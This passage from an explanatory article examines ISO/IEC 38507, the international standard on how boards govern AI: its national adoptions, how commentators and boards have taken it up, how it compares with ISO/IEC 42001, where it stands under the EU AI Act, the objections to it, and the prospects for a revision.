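| Brazil | ABNT NBR ISO/IEC 38507:2023 |

Standards Australia published its edition, *AS ISO/IEC 38507:2022* (2022), on 14 October 2022, six months after the international one, according to its catalogue entry. The years for the other national editions come only from their titles, which may repeat the year of the international text. JSA publishes the Japanese edition.

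A national standards body that adopts an international standard republishes it under its own number. Adoption makes the text easier to find and suggests that the body considered it useful, but it doesn't oblige companies to follow the standard or show whether people have read it.

Australian directors, for example, have had their own edition of the standard since 2022, but may not hear of it from their professional institute. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) publishes a free guide for boards with the Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026) has a list of 22 resources, none of which is an ISO standard. The omission is weak evidence of neglect, because the two institutes wrote or co-wrote 14 of the resources and the other eight are also Australian.

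### What commentators have said

The law firm CMS welcomed the standard in a 2022 article and hoped that the UK's AI Standards Hub, which helps organizations use standards, would promote it. Two CMS lawyers, Sam De Silva and Barbara Zapisetskaya, published largely the same text in Board Agenda, a publication for directors, so the two articles amount to one favourable opinion.

CMS is also a weak source for the standard's history. Its historical passage closely follows JDLA's report of Harada's 2020 session, from the Year 2000 problem through COBIT to the need for trust in management, so it does not independently confirm Harada's account.

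Academics have mostly described the standard in passing. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) calls it "essential guidance for governing bodies" in a review of existing frameworks, but does not test whether boards that follow it govern AI better.

Public authorities have also referred to the standard. The UK government's 2024 guidance for regulators, *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles*, lists ISO/IEC 38507 first among four standards to consider on accountability and governance, though it misdates the standard to 2002. The government said it was not endorsing any standard, and it suggested ISO/IEC 42001 for all five of its principles. In July 2026 an OECD analyst added ISO/IEC 38507 to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies as active, non-binding guidance. The entry summarizes the standard but has no information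 about who uses it.

### Do boards use it?

Several surveys report how much attention boards pay to AI, but their published findings don't cover which standards boards follow. More than 62% of directors who responded to the *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), by the US directors' association NACD, said they set aside time for the full board to discuss AI. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* surveyed 700 directors and executives in 56 countries and found that AI was not on the agenda of about a third of boards.

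Formal arrangements seem to be less common than discussion. MacAndrew (2026), in *OnBoard says board AI policy key, but lags behind in adoption*, reports a survey of more than 500 directors and executives by OnBoard, which sells software to boards. In the survey, 92% of directors used AI for board work, while 60% sat on boards with no formal AI policy. According to BSI's press release *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), only 24% of business leaders have an AI governance programme. OnBoard and BSI both sell products that such findings help to promote, but the figures at least suggest that many boards still need the kind of advice ISO/IEC 38507 contains.

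The Human Technology Institute's survey of 419 Australian directors, executives and other decision-makers in late 2025 comes closest to the standard's main concern. It asked who was primarily responsible for making sure that AI systems operate safely, lawfully and responsibly. Of the respondents, 52.9% named the chief executive or managing director and 21.8% named the board. These answers don't show that boards are ignoring ISO/IEC 38507, because the standard also leaves the running of systems to management. To test that, the survey would have needed to ask separately who is accountable for the results.

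Good practice by itself doesn't show that a board has used the standard either. The AICD and the Human Technology Institute describe how the Commonwealth Bank of Australia treats AI as a material risk and has a committee to challenge the riskier uses, and how its board holds the chief executive and other senior executives accountable. These practices fit ISO/IEC 38507, but they would also fit ordinary bank risk management, and the case study doesn't mention the standard.

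In UTS's *Navigating AI governance*, co-author Nicholas Davis says feedback credited the 2024 edition of the Australian guide with prompting structured discussion of AI in "thousands of boardrooms". He is describing his own work and gives no figures to support the claim. Still, no similar claim has come to light for ISO/IEC 38507.

### Why has ISO/IEC 42001 attracted more attention?

ISO (2023) published ISO/IEC 42001 twenty months after ISO/IEC 38507. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organization manages its AI. The two standards differ as follows:

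| | ISO/IEC 38507 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2022 | December 2023 |
| Leading role | Governing body | Top management |
| Content | Mostly advice | Requirements an auditor can check |
| Coverage | Whole organization | Whole organization or a chosen part |
| Certification | No | Yes |

Top management means whoever "directs and controls" the organization at the highest level. In a small firm, these people may also be the governing body. But if a company limits its management system to one division, top management means the people who run that division, so the division could earn a certificate with little involvement from the company's board.

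An organization seeking a certificate has to assess the risks of its AI, carry out internal audits and have its management review the results. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the standard's annex, grouped under nine objectives. An auditor can ask for the record of a risk assessment, but would find it much harder to check whether directors have informed themselves about AI "in general terms".

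Certification probably explains much of the difference in attention, because outsiders can require a company to have a certificate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a certified company, TechMed, whose German distributor requires evidence of mature governance in its contract. TechMed can meet this requirement with its certificate, but presumably not by stating that its directors have read ISO/IEC 38507.

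Certificates also create business for auditors and publishers. By September 2025, another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covered the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO's web page for ISO/IEC 38507 advertises a discounted package of ISO/IEC 42001 and an information security standard, but the package does not include ISO/IEC 38507. The "Get Certified" panel on iTeh's page for ISO/IEC 38507 could mislead buyers, because the standard is guidance. The same panel appears beside ISO/IEC 38500, which is also guidance.

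Timing may also explain the difference. ISO/IEC 42001 came out about a year after ChatGPT, when many more companies were looking for help with AI. Without figures for sales or use, it is hard to separate the effect of timing from that of certification.

A certificate doesn't replace the board's judgement, though. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out that ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organization's processes and leaves what counts as unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. In the earlier factory example, an auditor could confirm that managers had assessed the risk of scrapping sound parts and were checking the scores, but the certificate wouldn't show whether €10,000 of waste a month was a sensible limit. ISO/IEC 38507 is more useful for that decision, so a company could reasonably use both standards.

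### Where does it stand under the EU AI Act?

Following ISO/IEC 38507 gives a company no special legal status under the EU AI Act. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards organizations write at the European Commission's request. Nativi and De Nigris (2021), in *AI Standardisation Landscape*, explain that the Commission assesses each standard and, if it satisfies the request, publishes it in the EU's Official Journal. A standard gives a "presumption of conformity" only after this publication. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies can also show compliance in other ways.

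European bodies can adopt international standards for this purpose, and the European Commission prefers that they do, according to its *General FAQ*. But when an international standard does not align with the Act, they write a new one, as they did for quality management. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a documented quality management system, and the Commission asked for a standard on it. The result, EN 18286:2026, drew more than 1,100 comments at the committee draft stage, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

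BSI says that EN 18286 provides a presumption of conformity. Under the procedure that Nativi and De Nigris describe, the presumption depends on publication in the Official Journal, which BSI does not mention in its announcement.

EN 18286 has a much narrower audience than ISO/IEC 38507. If a hospital buys a high-risk diagnostic system, the company that puts it on the market needs the quality management system. The hospital's board still has to decide whether to use the diagnostic system and how closely to oversee it, and ISO/IEC 38507 could help with that.

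ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard either. In September 2025 ETUC reported that the European committee on AI standards had accepted a proposal to adopt it directly, with 21 votes for, none against and five abstentions. Adoption makes it a European standard but doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

In clause 5, ISO/IEC 38507 warns that uses such as facial recognition are increasingly likely to be challenged and could face new legal requirements. It says boards should be able to show how they meet any such obligations. A company subject to the EU AI Act could follow this advice by adopting EN 18286.

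### Objections to the standard

Published criticism of ISO/IEC 38507 is scarce, but comparing it with its rivals suggests some objections.

One criticism of ISO/IEC 38507 is that it gives an auditor little to check, which is partly true. An auditor could read a board's minutes to see whether it had set a risk appetite for AI, asked for reports and acted on them. But two auditors could read the same minutes and disagree about whether the oversight was sufficient, because the standard has no scale for judging it. One reply is that advice on judgement can't be reduced to a checklist without losing much of its value, and that companies wanting an audit can use ISO/IEC 42001. That seems right for a board trying to improve its own work, but the standard would give little help to an investor comparing two companies.

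The text also predates the spread of generative AI and of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. The group finished before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the standard's examples include route planning, face recognition and loan decisions. In the Australian survey, 32.5% of organizations reported at least one use of agents.

The standard's guidance has dated less than its examples. The group defined AI as a family of technologies, and its advice on decision automation applies directly to agents. It also warned that AI systems "can inadvertently circumvent existing governance controls", which describes a central problem with agents quite well. ISO/IEC 42001 is not much more specific about agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that only one of its provisions bears directly on them, the one that makes the degree of autonomy a factor in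 risk assessment.

Still, a board would need newer guidance for the details. The AICD and the Human Technology Institute recommend documenting which tasks an agent may perform, restricting what it can read or change, and logging its actions. They also cover "shadow AI", where staff use public tools without approval. ISO/IEC 38507 notes that an organization may already be using AI in its daily work, but its examples are satellite navigation, internet searches and office software, and don't include staff pasting customer records into a chatbot.

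A third objection is the price. ISO charges 179 Swiss francs for the standard, and the Australian edition costs A$147.51, while the Australian directors' guide is free. The cost is trivial for a large company but may make a small charity hesitate, especially since the free preview ends before the policy advice in clause 6. The paywall also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a company means when it says it follows the standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 isn't free either, so price alone can't explain why the older ISO/IEC 38507 gets less attention.

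### Has a revision begun?

There is no public sign of a revision to ISO/IEC 38507. ISO's page still lists the first edition at stage 60.60 (published) and shows no review. ISO normally reviews its standards within five years, so a systematic review should be due in 2027. Early work on a revision could already be under way, since it could begin as a separate project.

ISO/IEC 38507 builds on the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 38500, which it cites by year. ISO (2024) has since replaced that edition with one that adopts the principles of ISO 37000 and includes a framework for IT governance that used to be in a separate technical report. The new edition refers readers to ISO/IEC 38507 for advice on making sure that automated decisions are reasonable and justified, although ISO/IEC 38507 is still based on the 2015 text.

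This is untidy but unlikely to cause much trouble. The group had already drawn on ISO 37000 for part of its account of oversight. A board can use the 2024 principles for IT as a whole and ISO/IEC 38507 for AI, as long as it remembers that some terms come from the older edition. A revision would mainly need to update the references and examples.

The definitions of AI may also need review. They come from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's terminology standard, which SC 42's members were voting in September 2025 to amend to cover generative AI. The group cited that standard while it was still a draft, with a dash in place of the year, so it isn't clear whether any amendments would automatically apply to ISO/IEC 38507.

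CMS and the participants in Harada's 2020 session expected a standard for assessing AI governance, but none seems to have followed. ISO/IEC 42006 is for certifiers of management systems, not assessors of boards. ISO/IEC 18966, on managing and governing human oversight of AI, may be a closer match, but in September 2025 it was only a preliminary project and covered just one part of a board's work.
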